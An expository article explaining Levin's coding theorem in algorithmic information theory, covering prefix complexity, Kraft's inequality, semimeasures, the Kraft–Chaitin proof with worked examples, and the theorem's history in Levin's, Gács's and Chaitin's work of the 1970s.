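# Levin's coding theorem: statement, proof and origins

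## What the theorem says

Levin's coding theorem is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of the computer programs that produce it. According to the theorem, a computer running randomly chosen programs outputs a given string with probability 2^−n, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the shortest program for that string. The mathematician Leonid Levin published the theorem in the 1970s.

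An exact statement needs some preparation, because the obvious definition of a "randomly chosen program" leads to probabilities that add up to infinity.

### Programs, machines and plain complexity

A string is a finite sequence of zeros and ones. The notation |x| means the length of the string x, so |0110| = 4. A machine is an algorithm that takes a program, which is also a string, and either halts and outputs a string or runs forever. The complexity of x relative to a machine is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine output x.

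A string's complexity depends heavily on the machine. If the machine copies its program to the output, every string has a complexity equal to its length, however regular it is. If the machine reads its program as a binary number n and prints n zeros, a string of 1,000 zeros has complexity 10, because 1,000 has ten binary digits. On that machine, any string containing a 1 has no program.

A universal machine solves this problem because it can simulate every other machine after reading a header that identifies it. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, builds the header from a string a that describes the machine A. A marker follows each bit of a, 0 for "more to come" and 1 for "end", so the header has 2|a| bits. The universal machine then runs A on whatever follows the header. If a program p makes A output x, the header followed by p makes the universal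 machine output x. So switching from A to the universal machine raises the complexity of x by at most 2|a| bits, a bound that is the same for every x.

The invariance theorem states that the complexities defined by two universal machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings, because each machine can simulate the other. This bounded difference is usually written O(1). Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain it as the length of some fixed program, independent of every variable in the formula.

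The plain complexity C(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on a universal machine of this unrestricted kind. Because the universal machine can simulate the copying machine, C(x) is at most |x| plus a constant. Most strings come close to this bound. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k strings of length n have complexity below n − k. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

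### Why programs must mark their own end

The natural way to pick a random program is to toss a fair coin for each bit, which gives a particular program p probability 2^−|p|. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had the idea of adding these numbers up over all programs for x and calling the sum the probability of x. On an unrestricted universal machine the sum is infinite, as Bédard (2025) shows in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Take a machine that ignores its program and always outputs x, and let h be its header. Then h followed by any string is a program for x. There are 2^n continuations of n bits, each with weight 2^(−|h|−n), so together they contribute 2^−|h|. This contribution is the same for each of the infinitely many values of n, so the sum is infinite.

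Counting only the shortest program for each string doesn't help. Since C(x) ≤ |x| + c for some constant c, the 2^n strings of length n contribute at least 2^n · 2^(−n−c) = 2^−c to the sum of 2^−C(x) over all strings. This lower bound is again the same for every length, so the sum diverges, and no rescaling can turn 2^−C(x) into a probability distribution.

This happens because a run of coin tosses has no natural end, while an unrestricted machine can detect where its program ends without any of the program's bits marking the end. On a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape), the first blank square after the program marks the end. Bédard points out that the blank acts as a third symbol in an alphabet that should have only two.

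The remedy is to make each program carry this information itself. In a prefix-free machine, no halting program is the beginning of another halting program, and the programs are called self-delimiting. Chaitin's *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) describes such a machine concretely. Its reading head moves along the program in one direction only, and a computation succeeds only if the machine halts with the head on the last bit. If the machine halts after reading 0110, it never reaches the fifth bit of 01101, so 01101 is not a program.

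From here on, U is a fixed universal prefix-free machine, and the prefix complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. The invariance theorem also holds for prefix complexity. In Chaitin's construction, a header of i zeros and a one makes U simulate the i-th prefix-free machine, which adds i + 1 bits to the program. But a program that copies x out bit by bit must now also encode the length of x, and the simple bound that Gács gives is K(x) ≤ |x| + 2 log₂|x| + c. For a string of 1,000 bits, the middle term is about 20 bits.

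What these extra bits buy is Kraft's inequality, a basic fact about codes. It states that codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … belong to some prefix-free code exactly when

2^−l₁ + 2^−l₂ + … ≤ 1.

Take the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, an example that Grünwald and Vitányi use. The stream 0111100 splits into codewords in only one way, as 0, 111, 10, 0, and a reader can find the splits from left to right without any separators. To see why the inequality holds, match each codeword with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with it:

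- 0 corresponds to [0, 1/2)
- 10 corresponds to [1/2, 3/4)
- 110 corresponds to [3/4, 7/8)
- 111 corresponds to [7/8, 1)

A codeword of length l gets an interval of length 2^−l. If one string is the beginning of another, its interval contains the other's; otherwise the two don't overlap. So a prefix-free code is a collection of non-overlapping intervals inside an interval of length 1, and the interval lengths can't add up to more than 1. Conversely, if the intervals for a list of codeword lengths add up to at most 1, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists. It can be built by cutting off the intervals one after another from 0, in order of increasing codeword length. Each cut falls where an interval of the next size can begin, so each interval yields a codeword. Codeword lengths 1, 2, 3, 3 produce the code above. No prefix-free code has codeword lengths 1, 2, 2, 2, because their intervals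 add up to 5/4.

The shortest programs for different strings are all halting programs of U, so they form a prefix-free code, and the sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings is at most 1.

### Semimeasures and random programs

Solomonoff's sum now works as well. Let U run, and toss a fair coin each time it needs another bit. The probability that it halts with output x is the algorithmic probability

Q(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p for x.

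The values Q(x) add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, and to less than 1 because some programs never halt. If the coin tosses spell out the header of a machine that always runs forever, no output will ever appear, whatever the later tosses are, so the probability of that header is missing from the total. Q is therefore a discrete semimeasure, a function that gives each string a non-negative number, with a total of at most 1. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest assigning the missing probability to one extra outcome, "undefined".

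The theorem also depends on Q being lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can approximate it from below. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel, a few more steps of each at a time, and adds 2^−|p| to its estimate of Q(x) whenever a program p halts with output x. The estimate rises towards Q(x), but the algorithm cannot determine how close it is, since a program that is still running may halt much later or never. The function 2^−K(x) is also lower semicomputable, because finding a shorter program for x can only raise the estimate.

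A universal discrete semimeasure is a lower semicomputable semimeasure m that is as large as possible, up to a constant factor. This means that for every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ, there is a constant c > 0 with m(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for all x. Levin proved that one exists. There are many, but any two are within a constant factor of each other, so it matters little which one we fix as m.

This is a demanding requirement. For example, let μ give the string of n zeros the weight 1/(n(n+1)) for each n ≥ 1, and give all other strings weight 0. These weights add up to 1, so m must give the string of 1,000 zeros a weight of at least about c/1,000,000. But the average weight of a 1,000-bit string under m is at most 2^−1000, because there are 2^1000 such strings and their weights total at most 1. The same reasoning applies to any other pattern that an algorithm can generate.

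Neither K nor m is computable. For K, Bédard gives a formal version of Berry's paradox ("the smallest number that cannot be described in twenty syllables" is itself a short description). Suppose a program could compute K. Then another program could search through all strings for one with K(x) > B and output it. That program needs fixed instructions plus about 2 log₂B + 1 bits to write down B. If the instructions took 1,000 bits, then for B = 2,000 the whole program would have about 1,023 bits, but it would output a string that has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer.

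Suppose likewise that m were computable. For each n, an algorithm could then search for a string xₙ with m(xₙ) < 2^−n, and it would find one because the values of m over the infinitely many strings sum to at most 1. Giving each xₙ the weight 1/(n(n+1)), and adding the weights if a string repeats, would define a computable semimeasure that exceeds m at xₙ by a factor of more than 2^n/(n(n+1)). This factor grows without limit, which contradicts the universality of m.

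The total of m therefore can't be exactly 1. Gács shows that a lower semicomputable semimeasure with total 1 is computable, because its lower bounds can be raised until they add up to more than 1 − ε, and each value is then within ε of its bound. So requiring the total to be 1 would rule out a largest semimeasure.

### The three-way equality

The theorem is that m(x), Q(x) and 2^−K(x) agree up to a multiplicative constant. That is, there is a number c, the same for all strings x, such that the ratio of any two of the three lies between 1/c and c. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, states it with logarithms:

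K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1) = −log₂ Q(x) + O(1).

The name "coding theorem" comes from an older fact of information theory. If the probabilities of a set of outcomes are known, some prefix-free code gives each outcome of probability p a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. Levin's theorem provides such a code for Q, with programs as the codewords, even though no algorithm can compute the probabilities.

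A toy machine with only four halting programs makes the quantities concrete. On input 0 it outputs a, on 10 it outputs b, on 110 it outputs a again, and on 111 it outputs c. (The letters stand for three different strings.)

| Output | Programs | Q | 2^−K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 110 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| b | 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| c | 111 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

The two quantities are equal for b and c, but Q is slightly larger for a because a has a second program. Q can never be smaller, since the sum includes the shortest program for the string. The hard part of the theorem is proving that Q is never much larger.

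With three outputs, one ratio is obviously the largest. U has infinitely many outputs, and Bédard explains why one might expect the ratios to have no upper bound. If a string has three shortest programs and four more that are one bit longer, then Q(x) is already at least 5 · 2^−K(x). For longer strings, that factor of 5 could seemingly reach five million and keep growing.

On a machine that isn't universal, the total weight of a string's programs can far exceed the weight of its shortest program. Consider a machine whose programs consist of n ones, a zero and then n arbitrary bits, and which outputs n zeros. For each n there are 2^n programs of length 2n + 1. Their total weight is 2^−(n+1), which is 2^n times the weight of any one of them. But U can also simulate a machine that outputs the same n zeros without reading the n arbitrary bits, so on U the string has a program of n + 1 bits plus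 a header.

The theorem guarantees that a shortcut like this always exists, even where the waste is harder to spot. In the words of Gács, "if an object has many long descriptions then it has a short one". If 2^50 different programs of 150 bits each make U output x, together they contribute 2^50 · 2^−150 = 2^−100 to Q(x). So K(x) is at most 100 plus a constant, and x has a program about 50 bits shorter than any of those. The 2^50 programs may have nothing visible in common, and the short one need not be a part of any of them. It exists because at most 2^100 strings can have a probability of 2^−100 or more, so about 100 bits are enough to single out x among them.

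Conversely, suppose x has a 100-bit program. Adding a short instruction at the front to read and ignore 50 further bits gives 2^50 programs for x, each 150 bits long plus the length of the instruction.

### What the constant means

An additive constant of c bits in K(x) corresponds to a factor of 2^c in the probability. The constant doesn't depend on x, but it does depend on U, which limits what we can learn from the theorem about a particular short string. For any string, say 0110, we can build a new machine that outputs 0110 on the program 0, and on a program that begins with 1 drops the 1 and behaves like U. The new machine is prefix-free and universal. It gives 0110 a complexity of 1 and raises the complexity of every other string by at most one bit. Gács similarly remarks that a suitable universal machine can reduce the plain complexity of any chosen string to 0. He adds that limiting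 the size of the machines' instruction tables would also limit how much complexities can differ between two universal machines.

The theorem is trivial for any finite collection of strings, since a large enough constant covers them all. It is informative because one constant works for infinitely many strings, and in practice it is useful for long ones. If the constant were 1,000 bits, the theorem would be useless for a 20-bit string, because it would allow Q(x) to differ from 2^−K(x) by a factor of 2^1000. For a string whose shortest program has a million bits, the same constant would be an error of 0.1% in K(x).

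## The proof, step by step

### Building a largest semimeasure

The proof starts by constructing m, a lower semicomputable semimeasure that is at least a constant times every other one. The idea is to take a weighted average of all of them. Each comes from an algorithm, so they can be numbered μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, and we can try

m(x) = 1/2 · μ₁(x) + 1/4 · μ₂(x) + 1/8 · μ₃(x) + …

The weights add up to 1, so the total of m is at most 1. Since m(x) ≥ 2^−i · μᵢ(x) for every i, m is also at least a constant multiple of each semimeasure on the list, as required. For example, if a semimeasure is number 20 on the list, m is at least about a millionth of it everywhere.

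But m must itself be lower semicomputable, so an algorithm has to produce the list. It can list all programs, but many of them don't describe a semimeasure, and no algorithm can pick out the ones that do. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, therefore repair every program. They treat a program as producing a stream of lower bounds, each of the form "the value at x is at least r". They keep a table of the best bound for each string, starting with zeros, and enter a new bound only if the table's total stays at most 1. Whatever the program does, the table then describes a semimeasure. If the program already described a semimeasure, its bounds never total more than 1, so the repair changes nothing.

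The repaired list therefore contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure and nothing else. We approximate m(x) by running the first n repaired programs for n steps each, adding up their current bounds for x with the weights above, and letting n grow.

The weights 2^−i give a needlessly small constant to a simple semimeasure that comes late on the list. Gács shows that the values of m at the programs on the list can serve as weights instead. A semimeasure with a self-delimiting program of k bits then gets a constant of about 2^−k.

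### Two easy inequalities and a hard one

With m in hand, the theorem follows from a chain of inequalities that ends where it begins:

2^−K(x) ≤ Q(x) ≤ c₁ · m(x) ≤ c₂ · 2^−K(x).

The first holds because the sum Q(x) includes the term for the shortest program for x. The second holds because Q is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and m is at least a positive constant times any such semimeasure.

The third inequality means that a string with high probability has a short program. Proving this is harder than the similar task of building a randomised machine that outputs each x with probability exactly m(x). Shen and colleagues describe such a machine. It reads its coin tosses as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 while running the algorithm that approximates m from below. Whenever the estimate for x rises, the machine gives x a new interval as long as the rise, just to the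 right of all earlier intervals. It outputs x as soon as the tosses determine that the random number lies in one of x's intervals.

The intervals for x have total length m(x), but there may be thousands of them, all tiny. As in the argument for Kraft's inequality, a program of length l corresponds to a single interval of length 2^−l, called a binary interval. So to give x a short program, we need one unbroken interval whose length is at least a fixed fraction of m(x).

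### Why an ordinary code fails

If m were computable, the Shannon–Fano code, a standard method from information theory, would give short enough codewords. It assigns the strings, in some order, consecutive pieces of the interval from 0 to 1, with lengths m(x₁), m(x₂), and so on. The largest binary interval inside each piece gives the codeword for that string. This interval is at least a quarter as long as the piece, so the codeword has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits.

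To decode, a machine needs the endpoints of the pieces, which depend on the values of m. It only has lower bounds on these values, and the bounds keep growing. Suppose the first two strings in the order are a and b, and their current estimates are 0.15 and 0.30. The piece for b runs from 0.15 to 0.45, and its codeword is 010, which corresponds to [1/4, 3/8). If the estimate for a rises to 0.40, b's piece shifts to run from 0.40 to 0.70, and its codeword changes to 100. A decoder that has already output b for 010 can't take the output back. It also can't keep the old codeword alongside the new ones, because if the estimate for a later reached 0.5, a would get the codeword 0, which is a prefix of 010.

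So a codeword has to be permanent once assigned. When the estimate for a string rises, the string needs an additional, shorter codeword in unused space, but adding one at every rise would take too much space. If an estimate climbs from 0.10 to 0.40 in steps of 0.01, and the string gets a new interval of the full estimated length at each value, the intervals have a total length of 7.75, but only 1 is available.

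To avoid this, the proof assigns a string a new interval only when its estimate passes a new power of two. In the same example, the estimate has already passed 1/16 when it reaches 0.10, and it passes 1/8 and 1/4 during the climb. Intervals half as long as these three powers take up only 1/32 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 7/32. Each of a string's intervals is at least twice as long as the one before, so all the earlier ones together are shorter than the last.

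### Assigning programs to requests as they arrive

One more obstacle is that the codeword lengths arrive in an unpredictable order and the list may never end, so we can't handle them in increasing order, as the construction behind Kraft's inequality did in the previous section. A careless choice of codeword can then block a later one. Suppose the requested lengths are 2, 2 and 1, whose Kraft sum is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. If the first two requests receive 00 and 10, no codeword of length 1 is left, because 0 is a prefix of 00 and 1 is a prefix of 10.

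Chaitin proved that a simple rule avoids this. A request is a pair (x, n), which asks for a program of length n that outputs x. The requests arrive one at a time, and each gets the first free program of length n in alphabetical order. A program is free if it is neither the beginning nor an extension of a program already assigned. In the example, the requests receive 00, 01 and 1. The rule never fails as long as the sum of 2^−n over all requests is at most 1. This result, an online version of Kraft's inequality, is now often called the Kraft–Chaitin theorem.

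Chaitin credits the argument to N. J. Pippenger. Assigning a program uses up its binary interval. Pippenger observed that the unused part of [0, 1) always consists of finitely many binary intervals whose lengths are different powers of two, increasing from left to right. Chaitin leaves the verification to the reader, but it is short.

The unused part starts as the single interval [0, 1). Suppose the unused part has this form when a request arrives for an interval of length w = 2^−n.

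- If every free interval is shorter than w, their lengths are different powers of two below w, and these add up to less than w. The unused length is then less than w, so the requests, including the new one, total more than 1. This contradicts the assumption.
- Otherwise, the rule picks the left end of the first free interval that is long enough. (It can't pick a place further left, because the free intervals there total less than w.) If that interval has length w, it disappears from the list, and the others still have the required form.
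- If it has a greater length w′, the part that remains after cutting off w splits into binary intervals of lengths w, 2w, 4w, …, w′/2, from left to right. Everything free to their left is shorter than w, and everything free to their right is longer than w′. So the lengths are still different and still increase.

Shen and colleagues compare the task to managing a computer's memory when no process releases memory. Their version of the rule keeps a list of free intervals and always uses the smallest one that is large enough. Since the intervals get longer from left to right, this is the same choice as Chaitin's.

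### From growing estimates to short programs

The remaining step is to make the requests. Chaitin's rule is to request a program of length n + 1 for x whenever the estimate shows that the probability of x exceeds 2^−n. Chaitin applied it to the output probabilities of a machine, but the argument only requires that they form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it also works for m.

To check that the requests fit, take a string x with m(x) > 0, and let N be the smallest n for which m(x) > 2^−n. Sooner or later the estimate exceeds 2^−N, 2^−(N+1), 2^−(N+2) and so on, which leads to requests of lengths N + 1, N + 2, N + 3, …. Their total is

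2^−(N+1) + 2^−(N+2) + 2^−(N+3) + … = 2^−N < m(x).

The requests for all strings therefore total at most 1, so the rule can satisfy every one. The shortest program for x has N + 1 bits. Because N is the smallest possible choice, m(x) ≤ 2^−(N−1), so N + 1 is at most −log₂ m(x) + 2.

Most of these requests are unnecessary. Once x has a program of length 3, further programs of lengths 4, 5 and 6 don't help. A request is needed only when the estimate passes a larger power of two than before, and the remaining requests still fit because there are fewer of them. The following example does this for three strings a, b and c. The last column lists the lengths of the free intervals from left to right.

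| New estimate | Power of two passed | Request | Program | Free intervals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 0.15 | 1/8 | (a, 4) | 0000 | 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
| c: 0.10 | 1/16 | (c, 5) | 00010 | 1/32, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
| b: 0.30 | 1/4 | (b, 3) | 001 | 1/32, 1/4, 1/2 |
| a: 0.40 | 1/4 | (a, 3) | 010 | 1/32, 1/8, 1/2 |

The four programs take up 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 11/32 of the space. If the estimates don't rise any further, the ideal lengths, −log₂ of the probabilities, are 1.32 bits for a, 1.74 for b and 3.32 for c. The shortest programs have 3, 3 and 5 bits, so each is within 2 bits of the ideal. The first program for a, 0000, remains valid but doesn't affect this bound, because a also has a shorter program.

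These programs run on a machine D, the decoder. Given a program p, D starts the approximation of m from the beginning, makes the same requests in the same order and assigns the same programs. When it assigns p to a string, it outputs that string and halts. The assigned programs form a prefix-free code, so D is a prefix-free machine. D doesn't need an end marker. Chaitin has such a machine read another bit only when it has already found a longer program that begins with the bits read so far, since those bits then can't be a complete program.

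U can simulate D after reading a header of some fixed length h. Every program for D becomes a program for U that is h bits longer, and therefore

K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 2 + h.

This is the third inequality, with the constant 2^(2+h) between m(x) and 2^−K(x), and it completes the proof.

The last step relies on U simulating each other machine with only a fixed number of extra bits, and the ability to simulate them isn't enough alone. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Vitányi describes a machine that runs a program q only if it is written twice, as qq. This machine can compute everything that U can, but all its programs are twice as long. The shortest one for x has 2K(x) bits, and 2^−2K(x) is smaller than m(x) by a factor that grows without limit.

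The proof also shows how a string with many long programs gets a short one. In the earlier example, 2^50 programs of 150 bits all output x. Suppose the decoder approximates Q instead of m. As it finds more of these programs, its estimate for x rises towards 2^−100. When the estimate passes 2^−101, x gets a program of 102 bits. This program marks a place in the order in which the decoder assigns programs, rather than describing how to compute x. To run it, the decoder has to repeat the whole search up to that point, which can take far longer than running any of the 150-bit programs.

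### A simpler proof that costs two more bits

Gács proves the theorem without the online version of Kraft's inequality. The proof lists all pairs (x, k) with 2^−k < m(x) in the order an algorithm discovers them. For each pair, it cuts an interval of length 2^−(k+1) from the left end of the unused space. These intervals don't have to be binary intervals, so they fit together without gaps, and their total length is at most 1 by the same geometric series as before. The largest binary intervals inside the pieces cut for x give the programs for x.

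Each simplification adds up to 2 bits to the program for x. The longest piece for x has length at least m(x)/4, and the largest binary interval inside it is at least a quarter as long as the piece. So the decoder in this proof has a program for x of at most −log₂ m(x) + 4 bits.

The four requests in the table show the difference. If we cut the pieces from left to right, the first two, for a and c, are [0, 1/16) and [1/16, 3/32), and they give the same programs as before. The piece for b is then [3/32, 7/32), which contains no binary interval of length 1/8, so the best program for b is 0010, with 4 bits instead of 3. The second piece for a is [7/32, 11/32), and its program, 0100, is also one bit longer than before.

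The coding theorem is Theorem 4.3.3 in Li and Vitányi's textbook *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. Leuenberger (2024) reports in the mailing list discussion *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem* that the textbook's proof takes almost two pages and also gives a loss of 4 bits, measured on a machine T built for the purpose.

### How large is the constant?

The 2 or 4 bits lost in coding are the same whatever U is. The header length h depends on U and is probably much larger, because the header has to describe the whole decoder, including the search through all programs and the bookkeeping for the intervals.

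The length of the header depends heavily on how U identifies other machines. On the universal machine that Chaitin constructs, the header for the i-th machine has i + 1 bits. If it takes 500 bits to write down the decoder's instruction table, up to 2^500 other tables of that size could come before it, so the header could be on the order of 2^500 bits long. The header from the previous section, which has a marker after each bit of the description, would need only 1,000 bits for the same decoder.

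Leuenberger asked on the mailing list whether anyone had estimated the constant. John Tromp, who has designed a small universal machine, answered that few people have specified a universal machine in enough detail to estimate it. Chaitin did so with machines based on the programming language LISP, and he proved the core of the coding theorem in a book about them. He did not write the program that would determine the constant.

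For comparison, Tromp cited another theorem, the symmetry of information, which relates the complexity of a pair of strings to the complexity of each string. One half of it takes 2,872 bits on Chaitin's LISP machine and 784 bits on Tromp's machine, which is based on the lambda calculus (a minimal notation for functions). Tromp expected a LISP program for the coding theorem to be "far larger" than 2,872 bits. This is an informed guess, not a lower bound, since a shorter program might exist.

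We can save bits by leaving out m. To compare only Q with 2^−K(x), the decoder can approximate Q by running the programs of U and doesn't need the list of all semimeasures. Chaitin's original proof does this. Leuenberger also considered it unnecessary to go through m. He later announced a more direct proof, with a constant about as large as the one for the symmetry of information, but didn't include it in the discussion.

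The size of the constant matters to researchers who estimate m by computer experiments and then use the coding theorem to calculate the complexity of particular strings. Vitányi objects that they mention the constant but ignore it in their conclusions, and doubts that the method can work unless someone finds a proof of the theorem without a large constant.

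## Who proved what between 1970 and 1975

The parts of this proof were published over several years, some in Russian and some only as claims. Levin had the function m by January 1971. He and Peter Gács stated the theorem in 1974, and Gregory Chaitin published the first full proof in 1975. Their notation differs from today's, so the formulas below use the symbols of the previous sections.

### Solomonoff's a priori probability

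Solomonoff wanted a rule for predicting how a sequence of observations continues. He meant his sum over programs to give each string a probability before any observations, hence the name "a priori probability". He described the idea in technical reports in 1960 and 1962 and in two journal articles in 1964. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov published the definition of plain complexity, which he had found independently. He later acknowledged that Solomonoff had published first.

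Solomonoff's articles were not rigorous. He wrote of one formula that if it turned out to be meaningless or inconsistent, it should be changed in a way that kept his methods valid. Levin, Kolmogorov's student, recalls that Kolmogorov told him to read and cite Solomonoff, but that he soon gave up in frustration.

One difficulty was the infinite sum described in the first section. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an overview of his research, Levin points to another, which concerns programs that never finish. Solomonoff worked with measures, for which the probability that an output begins with x equals the sum of the probabilities for x0 and x1. But a program can print x and then run forever without printing another bit. If the probability that an output begins with x is 1/2, and nothing follows x in a quarter of these cases, the probabilities for x0 and x1 add up to only 3/8. Levin allowed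 for such losses by requiring only that the probability for x be at least the sum of those for x0 and x1. A function that meets this requirement is called a continuous semimeasure.

### The survey of 1970

Levin's theory first appeared in *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts* (1970), a survey he wrote with Alexander Zvonkin, another of Kolmogorov's students. Kolmogorov suggested the survey and helped edit it. In it, K(x) denotes plain complexity, now written C(x).

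Theorem 3.3, which the survey credits to Levin, establishes a universal semimeasure for sequences. It concerns algorithms that read a sequence of bits and print another sequence bit by bit, never taking a bit back. When the input bits are coin tosses, each algorithm has some probability of producing output that begins with x. According to the theorem, one algorithm gives every x at least a constant times the probability that any other algorithm gives it. Zvonkin and Levin call the resulting function R; it is now usually written M(x). In the proof, the first coin tosses select an algorithm and the rest serve as its input. If selecting an algorithm takes k tosses, M is at least 2^−k times the semimeasure that algorithm produces.

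Zvonkin and Levin also call this function "a priori probability". They calculate that after n zeros, the probability that the next bit is a one is roughly 1/n for most n, up to logarithmic factors, because most numbers n take about log₂ n bits to specify. They warn against applying this carelessly to sunrises. If the sun has risen every day for 10,000 years, the probability that it won't rise tomorrow would be about 1 in 3,650,000 only if we knew nothing else about the sun.

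In a footnote to their survey, Zvonkin and Levin come close to defining the discrete function m. They suggest considering the a priori probability of the string that consists of n zeros and a one, but don't develop the idea. As a function of n, this probability is a universal discrete semimeasure. None of the strings 1, 01, 001, … is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. And for any lower semicomputable semimeasure μ on the numbers, some algorithm prints n zeros and a one with probability μ(n), so M gives this string at least a constant times μ(n).

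Theorem 3.4, also Levin's, connects M with the length of programs. It uses the decision complexity KR(x), which A. A. Markov and D. W. Loveland had introduced. This is the length of the shortest program that outputs the i-th bit of x when given i, for every position i in x. Such a program doesn't need to know where x ends. For example, "always answer 0" works for every string of zeros, so KR(x) is bounded for these strings, while their plain complexity is about log₂ n for most lengths n. The theorem states that KR(x) and −log₂ M(x) differ by at most

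2 log₂ KR(x) + O(1).

The logarithm comes from encoding the program's length. Let p be a shortest program of this kind for x. An algorithm that reads coin tosses can use p to print x, but p doesn't mark its own end, so the tosses must first encode the length of p in a self-delimiting form, which takes about 2 log₂|p| bits. Hence −log₂ M(x) is at most KR(x) + 2 log₂ KR(x) + O(1).

Conversely, suppose M(x) is slightly above 2^−n. Given n, an algorithm can search for all strings whose probability exceeds 2^−n. These strings form a growing tree, which always has fewer than 2^n tips because the probabilities of different tips add up to at most 1. When the last fork on the path to x appears, the number of tips rises to some value i. The number never falls, so the algorithm can identify this fork by waiting until the count reaches i. Writing down i takes about n bits, and one more bit selects the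 branch that leads to x. After that the path has no forks, so the algorithm can read off the remaining bits of x. The program must also contain n, which adds about 2 log₂ n bits.

This isn't yet the coding theorem, because M(x) is the probability that an output begins with x, not that it is exactly x, and the programs that define KR(x) are not self-delimiting. The error bound also grows with the complexity, whereas in the coding theorem it is a single constant for all strings. For KR(x) = 1,000, the error can be about 20 bits, or a factor of a million in the probability.

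### Levin's letters and dissertation

Levin submitted the survey in August 1970. Over the following months he wrote several undated letters to Kolmogorov about sharper definitions of complexity. Bienvenu and Shen published translations of the letters in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009).

In one letter, Levin shows that plain complexity is too coarse for a definition of randomness. Under that definition, a string x would be random for a distribution P if its complexity is close to −log₂ P(x). As a counterexample, Levin gives every string x of length up to 2^100 the probability 2^−(|x|+100). There are about 2^100 possible lengths, and the strings of each length have a total probability of 2^−100, so the probabilities sum to about 1. For each string, −log₂ P(x) is |x| + 100, but the plain complexity is at most |x| plus a constant, which is about 100 bits too low. None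 of these strings therefore counts as random, even though P produces only these strings. Those 100 bits correspond to the length of the string, which a self-delimiting program has to specify and a plain program doesn't.

In the letter, Levin's remedy was what is now called monotone complexity, rather than self-delimiting programs. The monotone complexity of x is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, on a machine where extending a program can only extend its output. He then modified this definition to obtain a complexity that matches −log₂ M(x). The modification was necessary because monotone complexity and −log₂ M(x) are not equal up to a constant, as Gács proved in 1983.

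A third note contains a hint of the discrete probability. To define a particular number, Levin first wrote "the sum of the a priori probabilities of all natural numbers", but he crossed this out and used another series.

Levin's dissertation of January 1971, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), has a separate theorem on the discrete probability. Levin noted that mathematicians were using about ten quantities similar to complexity, and he looked for a common description. He described each quantity as the smallest function f, up to a constant, that an algorithm can approximate from above and that isn't small for too many strings. The quantities differ in what counts as too many. For plain complexity, the condition is that at most 2^a strings have f(x) < a.

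Levin proved that the strictest condition of this type, once any computable lower bound has been subtracted from f, is

the sum of 2^−f(x) over all strings x ≤ 1.

He called the smallest function that satisfies it p(x). In a footnote, he described p(x) as the logarithm of the largest semicomputable probability distribution on the natural numbers. In today's notation, p(x) is −log₂ m(x).

The next theorem in the dissertation compares p(x) with K(x), which again means plain complexity. Up to additive constants,

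C(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) ≤ C(x) + 2 log₂ C(x).

The first inequality holds because the new condition is stricter than the old one. If the sum of 2^−f(x) is at most 1, at most 2^a strings can have f(x) < a. For the second inequality, Levin gives each string of complexity a the weight 2^−a/a². There are at most 2^a such strings, so their weights add up to at most 1/a². The total weight over all a is finite because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges, and multiplying the weights by a constant brings the total down to 1.

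So the dissertation contains one side of the coding theorem, −log₂ m(x), but not the other. Levin compared this quantity with the length of the shortest ordinary program for x and found a logarithmic gap. He didn't yet present it as the length of the shortest program of another kind.

### A rejected thesis and short papers

This omission is weak evidence of what Levin knew at the time. Levin explains in *1971 dissertation of Leonid A. Levin*, a note on his website, that Soviet dissertations had to be based on published work, so he left out many related results. The dissertation also reached few readers, since only a few copies circulated and only an extended abstract appeared in print.

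Levin's difficulties were political. He was Jewish and outspoken, and he had ignored the party's instructions as an elected leader in the Communist youth organisation. V'yugin (2019) recalls in *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)* that the secret service and the university's party committee kept him out of graduate school in 1970, despite Kolmogorov's support. Kolmogorov found him a job, and Levin defended his dissertation in Novosibirsk in 1971. All the reviewers supported it, but the jury rejected it and mentioned his "unclear political position" in its report. This effectively barred him from earning the degree anywhere in the Soviet Union.

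Levin realised that he might soon also be unable to publish. Between 1973 and 1977 he rushed out short articles with many claims and few proofs. V'yugin describes an extreme case, a note on search problems that later became famous as one of the origins of the P versus NP question. In it, Levin announced an optimal search algorithm without proving that it was optimal or even describing it. Kolmogorov helped by endorsing papers for *Doklady*, the journal of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

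### The articles of 1974 and 1975

The coding theorem appeared in one of these short articles, Levin's *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability Theory* (1974). Its main subject is the amount of information that one object contains about another. Levin defined prefix complexity and stated that its two definitions, −log₂ m(x) and the length of the shortest self-delimiting program, agree up to a constant. He gave no proof, but referred to an article by Gács and to a paper of his own that was not published until 1976. Levin's article also omitted the proofs of its main results, as Vereshchagin (2019) notes in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*.

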